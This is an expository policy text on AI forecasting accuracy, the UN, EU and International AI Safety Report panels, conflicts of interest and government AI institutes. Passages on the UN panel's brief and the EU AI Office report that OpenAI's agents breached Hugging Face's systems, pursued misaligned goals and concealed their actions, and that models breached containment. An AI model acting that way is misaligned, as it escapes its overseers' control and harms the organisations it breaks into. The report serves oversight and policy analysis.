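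The table gives some of the forecasts Todd discusses, and the Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecast of METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate.

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd: AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
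| Median panel expert in spring 2026: a time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress: the largest AI company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026 | about $65 billion |

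Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misjudged how scores grow. When a score keeps doubling, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one after a few doublings.

Some forecasters did better than Todd's summary suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median respondent to one survey predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The median forecast was also close on most other tests, though it was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. Forecasts for the following year are easier than longer ones, so the time span, rather than who answered, may explain part of the difference.

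The Forecasting Research Institute has a longer record from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions with known answers. Experts answering questions in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall, but the experts did better on AI. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given an 8.6% chance of this happening by then, and the superforecasters had given 2.3%.

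Across four questions about AI, the actual results were about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters', assuming the questions were independent. They clearly were not, because rapid improvement in language models drove all four results, so the experts' advantage is closer to one correct judgment than to four.

The tournament also counts against Mizrahi's argument, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, that experts judging under uncertainty do little better than novices and have much the same biases. A sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual experts and superforecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than choosing one group over the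 other would have.

### What company leaders' accuracy proves

If company leaders came closest, Todd's comparison supports the conclusion that a biased forecaster can be more accurate than a neutral one, but not that officials should stop discounting forecasts from people with a financial interest. A forecaster's average squared error equals the square of their bias plus the variance of their other errors. Suppose a company leader's dates are six months too early on average, with other errors that have a standard deviation of six months, while a neutral outsider has no bias but a standard deviation of 18 months. The leader's typical error is then about 8.5 months and the outsider's is 18. An official who knew the leader's bias could add six months to every date and reduce the leader's typical error to six months.

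Leaders of AI companies may make smaller forecasting errors because they see unreleased models. They also decide what their companies build and when to release it, so some of their forecasts are closer to plans than to predictions.

But optimists of every kind look accurate when progress is fast. On climate technology, the tournament's experts were less accurate than its superforecasters because they were more optimistic. Experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Technology leaders have also been far too optimistic at other times. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and none did. Officials cannot learn from eighteen months of unusually fast AI progress how much to discount leaders' forecasts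 once progress slows down.

The result also covers only one subject. A company leader who correctly predicts how capable the next model will be may still understate its dangers or exaggerate the cost of a safety rule, because the company has a different interest in each claim. Rao's accurate forecasts would justify listening to Rao about the pace of AI progress, but not accepting Rao's view of a licensing bill.

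A forecaster's accuracy about the near future, such as next year's test scores, gives a committee only weak evidence of whether they are right about distant catastrophic risks. In the tournament, participants who did well on the first 38 questions were no more or less worried about human extinction than those who did badly.

### A standing panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that one-off surveys are sensitive to how the organisers word the questions and who agrees to answer. By questioning the same people repeatedly, the Institute can see who changes their mind in response to evidence.

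The experts disagree a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. An official could therefore get very different answers from two panel members. Most of the forecasts were also far below company leaders' predictions.

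The panel has often underestimated the speed of AI progress so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 survey in which the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming test would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than predicted. But the model solved only five of 15 problems, so two or three lucky solutions would account for much of the gap.

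Officials should also read the panel's questions before quoting its answers. The 2050 date for AGI is the median expert's forecast of when most panel members will agree that AGI exists, assuming they agree before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement by then. Including the 20% chance of no agreement moves the date by which agreement is as likely as not to roughly 2057. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported answers to a similar question as if they were direct forecasts, and the Institute corrected it after readers found the error.

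A rule such as "trust AI experts over superforecasters" could be out of date within a year or two. Superforecasters had previously been further off than the experts, but in the spring 2026 survey they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

Repeated revisions in one direction are a warning sign. In surveys, AI researchers' forecasts have moved towards earlier dates for years. A well-calibrated forecaster should be as likely to be surprised by slow progress as by fast progress, so someone who expects to bring their date forward again next year should do it now. If Lind has moved the date from 2060 to 2050 and then to 2040, the committee has some reason to expect the next revision to be earlier too.

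AI systems can now make forecasts, which gives officials a cheap second opinion. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared professional forecasters with AI forecasting programs and found no significant difference between ten professionals and a team of the ten best programs. A team of all 274 programs did much worse, so choosing by past performance helped here, as it does in Cooke's method. But these were ordinary questions about whether an event will occur. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the things AI forecasters have yet to prove they can answer. A committee deciding whether to regulate automated AI research would have to ask conditional questions, because it needs to know what will happen if the bill passes and if it does not.

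## How scientific panels on AI choose members and report

A committee that cannot tell which of two experts is right can ask a *scientific panel*, a group of outside experts whom a policy body formally appoints to assess evidence. A panel saves officials from testing every expert themselves, but somebody still has to choose its members and decide how they will work.

First, a mandate sets out what the panel may study. Governments, institutions or the experts themselves then nominate candidates, and someone selects the members. Conflict-of-interest rules determine what members must disclose and when they must stand aside. The members write a draft, reviewers check it for mistakes, and on some panels governments must also approve the text. Officials may or may not use the finished report.

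An early decision about a panel's scope can limit its later work. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the founding resolution for the UN's AI panel, restricts the panel to non-military matters. The panel therefore cannot advise on autonomous weapons, even if its members have the relevant expertise.

### Independence, credibility and legitimacy

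A panel is *independent* if its members can reach and publish conclusions without pressure from anyone with a stake in them, such as governments, companies, funders or the panel's host organisation. It has *scientific credibility* if outsiders have good reason to think its conclusions follow from the evidence. It has *political legitimacy* if governments accept its right to advise them, usually because it represents them fairly and addresses their concerns.

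Changing a report's wording to win government support can make the report less credible to readers. Suppose a panel writes that developers cannot reliably control AI agents, but the government of a country with several developers will accept only that they "may face challenges". If the panel adopts the weaker wording, more governments will accept the report, but readers won't know whether the wording came from the evidence or from a negotiation. If the panel refuses, that government may disregard the report.

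When governments were designing the UN's AI panel, developing countries wanted some role in guiding it and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes this disagreement in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. A country has less reason to trust experts it had no part in choosing, but an expert who owes a place on the panel to a government may hesitate to embarrass it.

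The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, and governments agreed that no more than two could share a nationality or affiliation. The panel (2026) reports that companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models, yet each country has only two members. The limit excludes less expertise than this suggests, because it applies to nationality and not to the country where people work. In the United Nations' *Panel Members*, at least five members listed under other countries have posts at American universities or companies, including two Princeton professors listed under Senegal and Latvia. Officials in Senegal and Latvia might still prefer advisers who work there.

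### The UN panel

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places on the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them all. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* gives their terms as February 2026 to February 2029. Because the list had exactly as many names as places, the selection effectively happened before the Assembly voted. Guterres said the panel would let all countries, whatever their technological capacity, "engage on an equal footing", according to Euronews (2026).

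Under the resolution, the panel is to publish an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it may publish shorter briefs when it considers them necessary. The resolution contains no procedure for settling disagreements, reviewing drafts or deciding when a member with a conflict of interest must stand aside. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed rules and adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency". At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, a plenary of all member states decides such rules. Because the resolution is vague, the UN panel could start quickly and choose its own methods, but outsiders have few rules to hold it to.

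Governments also wanted to keep UN agencies, which compete for money and mandates, from influencing the panel's conclusions. Oweke reports that governments were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and wanted to draw on the wider UN system. In practice, that office coordinates the secretariat, and its staff handle fundraising and communications. The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. The drafting assistants come from the UN University and answer to the panel on substance.

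Even so, the panel's first report calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuing talks between developers, governments and scientists. Such a platform may be a good idea, but it would expand the UN's role, and readers cannot tell whether the panel's members or the UN staff who assisted them suggested it.

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. After one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, it published a preliminary report on 1 July, five days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. The report covers subjects from AI capabilities to child safety, and lists questions that cannot yet be answered from the evidence, such as whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to gains for whole economies. The United Nations (2026) expects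 the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027.

The panel's first brief followed on 21 September and examined how OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face's systems that summer. This topic was not among the examples of future briefs the panel had given in July. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that three conditions had come together in a real system rather than a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but the panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

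The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" so that world leaders gathering in New York could have it. The announcement includes the sentence "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That is a strong conclusion to draw even partly from one incident. An official would want to know how many of the 40 members agree and how many think better security would have been enough.

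### The EU panel

The scientific panel under the EU's AI Act has a narrower job. It helps the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. In a call for applicants, the European Commission (2025) listed tasks such as advising on which models pose systemic risk and helping to develop benchmarks and other tools. The Commission chooses the members, who must have up-to-date expertise, be independent of every AI provider and publish a declaration of their interests.

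Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can also send the AI Office a *qualified alert* on its own initiative. It may do so if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the provider and set out the facts and reasons behind it. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model or, if necessary, require the provider to reduce the risk.

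The Act presumes systemic risk only when a model's training reaches 10²⁵ operations. If researchers found that a model below this threshold could break into hospital networks, an alert from the panel could still lead the Commission to designate it as posing systemic risk. The panel can only raise the alert, and the Commission decides whether to act on it.

*AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which the European Commission published on 25 November 2026, mentions no qualified alert, but the panel had been at work for only five months. The Commission appointed its members in June 2026, a year after the call for applicants, and they first met in person on 23 November. That morning, the AI Office told them about its first enforcement actions. In the afternoon, they discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical,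 biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

By then, the panel had already helped the AI Office draw up its requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, contributing questions after a special meeting on 9 October. The Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. The UN panel wrote about the same kind of incident more quickly, but it has no legal power to make a company answer.

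### The International AI Safety Report

The third body exists to write a single series of reports. The UK led 28 countries and the EU in launching it in 2023 (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) and commissioned Bengio as chair. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice. Two shorter updates followed in October and November 2025, and the second full report appeared in February 2026.

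More than 30 people wrote the second report, and over 100 experts contributed. Specialists reviewed early drafts of the sections. A consolidated draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups, and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers considered the comments and decided what to change.

Government nominees gave only technical feedback, the chair had ultimate responsibility for the text, and nobody outside the writing team could veto a sentence. This stops governments from blocking findings they dislike, but it also gives them less reason to feel bound by the report. Bengio and colleagues list 32 countries and organisations that put forward nominees, including China but not the United States.

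The company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They could correct mistakes about their own models that few outsiders would notice, but could also press for gentler wording. Publishing their comments and the writers' replies would help readers distinguish corrections from attempts to soften the report.

The second report is also narrower than the first. It concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to others, including the UN panel. Covering fewer topics lets the same reviewers check each claim more closely.

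### Speed and review

The IPCC takes six to seven years to complete a cycle of reports. METR estimates that the length of the tasks AI can complete is doubling every 3.6 months, which would mean 20 doublings in six years. The trend is unlikely to continue that long, but even much slower growth would make an IPCC-style report on AI capabilities obsolete before publication.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel |
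|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | A bureau elected by governments | The chair chooses writers, governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints | The European Commission |
| Main output | Reports every six to seven years | Roughly yearly reports, with updates | Yearly reports and briefs | Advice and alerts |
| Outside review | Experts and governments, over several drafts | Experts, companies, civil society and government nominees | Optional, informal consultation | – |
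| Governments' power over the text | They approve the summary line by line | They can comment through nominees | None | None |

The IPCC works on its reports for years, so reviewers can examine successive drafts. Governments approve the summary line by line, which makes it awkward for them to reject it later but also gives them a chance to weaken the findings. Oweke notes that climate politics has made approval increasingly difficult.

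The UN panel gave up most of this. In its preliminary report, the panel says "wider consultation with external experts" will follow. The haste led to small errors. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where they presumably meant "unanimous", and the reference list includes the same edition of the International AI Safety Report twice. These errors are harmless, but a reviewer would probably have caught them and might have caught more serious ones too.

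Suppose a draft makes 200 factual claims, of which 10 are wrong, and two more years of review would correct eight of them. If 2% of the claims that are still current go out of date each month, about 75 will be out of date after two years. Correcting eight mistakes would justify a delay of only about two months, because about eight claims would go out of date in that time.

Readers can tell from a report's date that it may be outdated, but they have no similar sign that it contains a mistake. Findings also go out of date at different rates. In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that the length of some software tasks AI could complete was doubling every four to seven months, and by November METR's estimate was 3.6 months. Findings about how automation affected wages in the past will last much longer. The UN's combination of quick briefs and yearly reports makes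 sense if the panel uses briefs for claims about current models and gives subjects like wages a proper outside review.

### Disagreement among members

The UN panel presents its preliminary report as "a broad consensus", which no member has to endorse in every detail. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that this hides the differences one would expect among 40 experts from many disciplines. They want the panel to publish competing views and state how confident it is in each finding. They say the panel's mandate explicitly requires it to document disagreement. The founding resolution has no such requirement, but the panel describes its mandate that way in the report, so the criticism is fair.

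A broad consensus could mean that 38 of 40 members agree, or that only 30 do. If the 10 who disagreed were the panel's specialists on the subject, an official might do better to follow them. On some subjects the panel reports disagreement in the research, such as the wide range of forecasts for AI's economic effects, but it doesn't show how its own members divide.

Instead of counting votes, the panel could explain the main positions, the evidence for each, and what kind of specialist tends to hold it. A vote count alone would not be enough because the panel includes experts on children's rights, space radiation and quantum computing, whose votes on how to contain AI agents would be a poor guide to the evidence. Publishing names beside votes could also lead governments to pressure their nationals on the panel.

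Bengio and colleagues do not need to agree on a single position, because the chair is responsible for the text and the report need not represent any contributor's views. They consider it plausible that AI progress will slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically between now and 2030. Including all three possibilities avoids a false consensus, but an official who has to budget for one of them also needs to know how likely each is. For the 2026 edition, they therefore drew on forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

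### Industry ties on the UN panel

A *conflict of interest* is a financial, professional or personal stake that could bias an adviser's judgment. It does not prove that the adviser is biased. But the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of conflict can undermine the report of even a fully competent panel.

Oweke counted four UN panel members whose main posts in June 2026 were at large US technology firms. The UN's membership list supports this count. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. The count excludes members with ties to companies outside the US, such as Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops AI models, and Román Orús, who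 co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing. None of the 40 panel members lists a post at OpenAI or Anthropic.

In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. UN documents neither confirm nor refute this. The panel lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. But as Tucker and colleagues point out, the report gives no amounts or conditions and includes no declarations of members' interests. The list also covers only the panel's donors, though members' universities or institutes may have others.

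The UN defends itself by pointing to its procedures. Candidates must disclose all their financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and members must keep the information up to date. Members also promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. Kahl (2026) reports in *One Expert, Many Seats* that the UN assessed the declarations before nominating anyone and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including recusal (standing aside from a decision). If so, the UN could acknowledge conflicts, as reported in Ahmed's headline, because it had already found and dealt with them. Outsiders cannot check this without seeing the declarations or a list of recusals.

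The brief on OpenAI is also evidence against the simplest version of the charge, because people trying to please OpenAI's investors would be unlikely to write it. It doesn't rule out other biases, since a rival's employee might welcome criticism of OpenAI, and a donor worried about AI risk might welcome a warning about loss of control.

Other scientific bodies disclose more than the UN panel or manage conflicts more formally. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish full declarations and set up a committee with rules on recusal. They disclose that one of them, Dignum, served on the UN body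 that recommended creating the panel.

Members of the UN panel could recuse themselves with little disruption to its work. If all four employees of US technology firms stood aside from a brief about a competitor or business partner, 36 members could still write it.

### One scientist in several roles

Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. Kahl adds that Bengio chairs the group advising the Canadian AI Safety Institute and joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Bengio also founded two organisations that have received money from the UK government. Each appointment is easy to justify, since few scientists know the subject as well as he does. Kahl asks whether anyone has considered how the roles affect one another.

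One of the two organisations is Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In April 2025 the UK announced that it would award Mila a £720,000 contract without competition, partly because of its connection with Bengio, the report's chair. The report needed staff who answered to him, and Mila could employ them. The government assessed possible conflicts of interest, as the law requires. When a member of the House of Lords asked it to publish the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law required the government only to confirm that it had made the assessment.

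The other is LawZero, a nonprofit that the Alignment Project awarded up to £697,756 over 21 months for a project Bengio leads. The government told the House of Lords that the fund's advisory board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". This answers the most obvious worry but leaves open whether board members helped to set the fund's priorities, which could favour some applicants before anyone applies. The government did not answer the part of the question about declarations and recusals. Kahl presents these as questions for the institutions, not as evidence of wrongdoing by Bengio.

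Officials also learn less from agreement between panels when the same people have roles in both. Bengio and two other UN panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, had formal roles in the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The UN panel also cites that report when it warns that governments may have to act before the evidence is clear. An official who reads the warning in both places should not count it as two independent judgments.

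Sharing members has advantages too. Someone who knows both projects can keep them from duplicating work, and an experienced chair probably helped the UN panel publish within four months of its first meeting. Kahl suggests that each institution consider an expert's other roles when they are relevant to the work it is assigning. For the UN panel, this could mean asking someone who did not work on the International AI Safety Report to review the passages that rely on it.

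### Whether to exclude everyone with industry ties

The EU has shown that a government can fill a panel without employees of AI companies. The European Commission (2025) reasoned in its regulation setting up the panel that experts should be independent of any provider to avoid conflicts of interest. The rule matters more in the EU than at the UN because a qualified alert from the panel can have legal consequences. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* warns that AI companies could win court challenges to decisions if the panel were not impartial.

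The Council also argues that the Commission cannot manage the remaining conflicts, because companies have spent years funding academics and think tanks. By this reasoning, people with indirect ties should be excluded too. Enough applicants would probably remain. Fifteen of the 22 academics at a congressional roundtable had ties under the Tech Transparency Project's broad definition. If the UN's 2,600 applicants had ties at the same rate, about 830 would have none, or roughly 20 for each place.

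Those 830 might include excellent computer scientists, lawyers and economists, but few people who had recently trained a frontier model or investigated one that misbehaved. Almost all of that work takes place inside companies or with their permission. Excluding former employees would also remove some of the companies' best-informed critics, such as researchers who resigned over safety concerns.

A panel can use the knowledge of engineers at AI companies without giving them a vote on its conclusions. It could keep current employees off its membership but let them give evidence or comment on drafts, as company reviewers did for the International AI Safety Report. A former employee could join but take no part in work on their old employer, especially while still holding its shares. The UN panel has more need of people who know what to ask developers, because it can only request information,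 while the EU panel can rely on the AI Office to demand it.

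## How governments build technical expertise of their own

Governments also employ their own specialists, because an outside panel may need weeks to agree on a text and a minister may have to decide the same day whether to warn hospitals about a new AI model. Staff can follow one question for months and read documents that a company would not show to outsiders. They can also explain a result again to officials who did not understand it the first time and do not want to say so in public.

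### What in-house experts add

Much of the value of in-house specialists comes from noticing problems before anyone asks for their advice. In the hypothetical case of the computing threshold, a specialist in the ministry could have spotted the loophole before the consultation opened.

In-house experts also catch weak claims. A statistician on staff could question a figure like the 83% agreement rate announced for the UK water review before a minister relies on it.

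Governments have particular reason to test models themselves, because developers have a stake in the results. The UK set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. Several other national institutes use its free testing software, Inspect. A government tester has no product to sell but isn't entirely disinterested, since finding dangers strengthens an institute's case for funding.

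The ability to judge other experts is the hardest to hire for, because the people doing the hiring already need it. The Institute for Law & AI reports in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that US government hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to recruit and assess AI specialists quickly. A government without any specialists must choose its first ones much as Goldman's novice would, and those hires will probably interview all later candidates.

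### From a test result to a minister

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its findings need a lot of explanation before a minister can use them. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the institute compared models that anyone can download with closed models, whose developers control access. On tests of hacking skill, the downloadable GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

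A minister can't do much with a technical finding until somebody works out what it means in practice. For example, if a closed model becomes good at breaking into hospital networks in January, its developer can restrict who uses it, but a similar model that nobody can restrict may appear between May and August. Hospitals have roughly until then to fix their software. A colleague should then check how far the result depends on the choice of tests, and a manager has to decide whether it deserves ten minutes of the minister's week. By that point the finding may be only two sentences long, and whoever writes them decides whether to keep the uncertainty in the forecast.

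In November 2026, a warning from the AI Security Institute reached Parliament in about a day. The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, dated their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) 29 November. Burnham quoted it to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The directors believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control it, though they remained "highly uncertain". They also knew of no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

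Burnham read out the uncertainty along with the warning, whereas the senators Leach studied often dropped such caveats. But Burnham also said that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, which is a stronger claim than the one in the passage he quoted.

The letter probably moved so fast because Burnham was ready for it. He was about to face the committee and had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the directors dated it. He also wanted the G20 countries to agree on AI principles in 2027, when Britain leads the group. The letter clearly helped him make that case, but its timing does not show whether it changed his mind.

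### The British, American and European bodies

The institute's American counterpart began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. A new director appointed in April 2026 lost the job within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that an official described the appointment as interim from the start, and that the Commerce Department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the head of the centre's parent agency was still filling in as director.

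| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million, before a further £120 million announced in October 2026 | Up to $10 million | – |
| Pay | Exempt from the usual civil service limits | Federal pay ceilings | Commission pay scales |
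| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary, with White House backing | Legal power to demand documents and evaluate models |
| Influence | Advises ministers | Advises the Commerce Department and the White House | Enforces the rules itself |

The British budget in the table is inferred from ABC News' statement that the US centre gets about one-eighth as much. The addition to that budget comes from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If each specialist cost $300,000 a year with overheads, $10 million would pay for 33 of them and leave almost nothing for computing.

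Congress knows that the American centre's budget is small. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill to authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Even if the bill passes, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

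The centre has also stopped publishing its test results, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Unpublished results may still help the officials who see them, but legislators cannot use them to question those officials.

Two former officials told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, which had found it hard to coordinate with the Commerce Department. Critics worry that the administration could alter or suppress findings the industry dislikes. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money.

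Reporting to senior officials does not guarantee their attention. Under the October plan, the three officials would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton would run the cyber office temporarily. He was already director of national intelligence and coordinator of the government's AI policy. If the plan still holds, the centre will have to compete for the time of someone with three jobs.

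The EU AI Office depends less on politicians' attention because it can act on its own findings. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's models breached containment, it could demand answers from the companies without persuading a minister. But its outside scientific panel supplied some of the questions, so its legal powers do not replace the need for technical staff.

### Seventeen days without new models

The UK AI Security Institute has no legal right to test anything. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give it new models until US agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the official reason was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026)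 counts the latest case as the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The gap lasted only 17 days by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, but both companies had launched new models on 22 September. Once a model is public, the institute can still test it as any customer could, but too late for a flaw to be fixed before release.

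A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. This would put the institute in a firmer position than relying on companies' goodwill, but a company could delay its launch there, and might have to if its own government forbade sharing with the institute. EU law has a similar weakness because it covers only models that companies offer in the EU.

Governments can do some research without anyone's permission, because open models are free for anyone to download. If the British estimate holds, a government with no access to unreleased models could still study hacking skills four to seven months behind the frontier. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access. They suggest that it set requirements for private testing firms and develop ways to verify what developers and AI agents are doing. They also warn against spreading its technical staff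 too thinly, though the new tasks they propose might do that.

Britain depends on the companies for more than access. The same budget package includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will give it up to £200 million in credits to use their models. The credits may be useful, but officials who later regulate those companies will know that a public laboratory relies on them.

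### An adviser close to the prime minister

Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI. She had helped build the institute's research programme and could explain its results directly to the prime minister.

On 23 September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and take up a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. She was giving up both her full-time posts because of personal circumstances, and the government said it would appoint a new adviser in due course.

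News of the American request broke the next day. There is no sign that the two events were connected, and Leung remained available to give advice. But Britain was changing its most senior technical adviser during a dispute about access to models, which shows the risk of relying on one person who knows both the technology and the prime minister.

Another drawback of combining the posts is the conflict of interest. When a prime minister asks the adviser whether the institute needs more money, or whether its latest warning is sound, the adviser has to assess their own organisation. The adviser also becomes the kind of single filter Deutsch warned about. A formal letter from the directors is slower than a conversation, but it does not depend on who holds which post, and Parliament can read it.

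### Technology offices in legislatures

Legislators who want to check what ministers tell them about AI need specialists who don't work for those ministers. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to provide specialists of its own. Committee leaders requested studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, had to approve each one. The office sent the full report to the committee that requested it and made summaries available to every member.

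A board balanced between the parties made it hard for either to use the office against the other. Leaving requests to committee leaders kept the work relevant to Congress, but it also made the office less likely to study a problem that none of them had noticed.

Transformer puts the office's output at about 750 reports in 23 years, or roughly 33 a year. The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $670,000 a report. This average is only a rough guide because the work ranged from quick advice to long studies.

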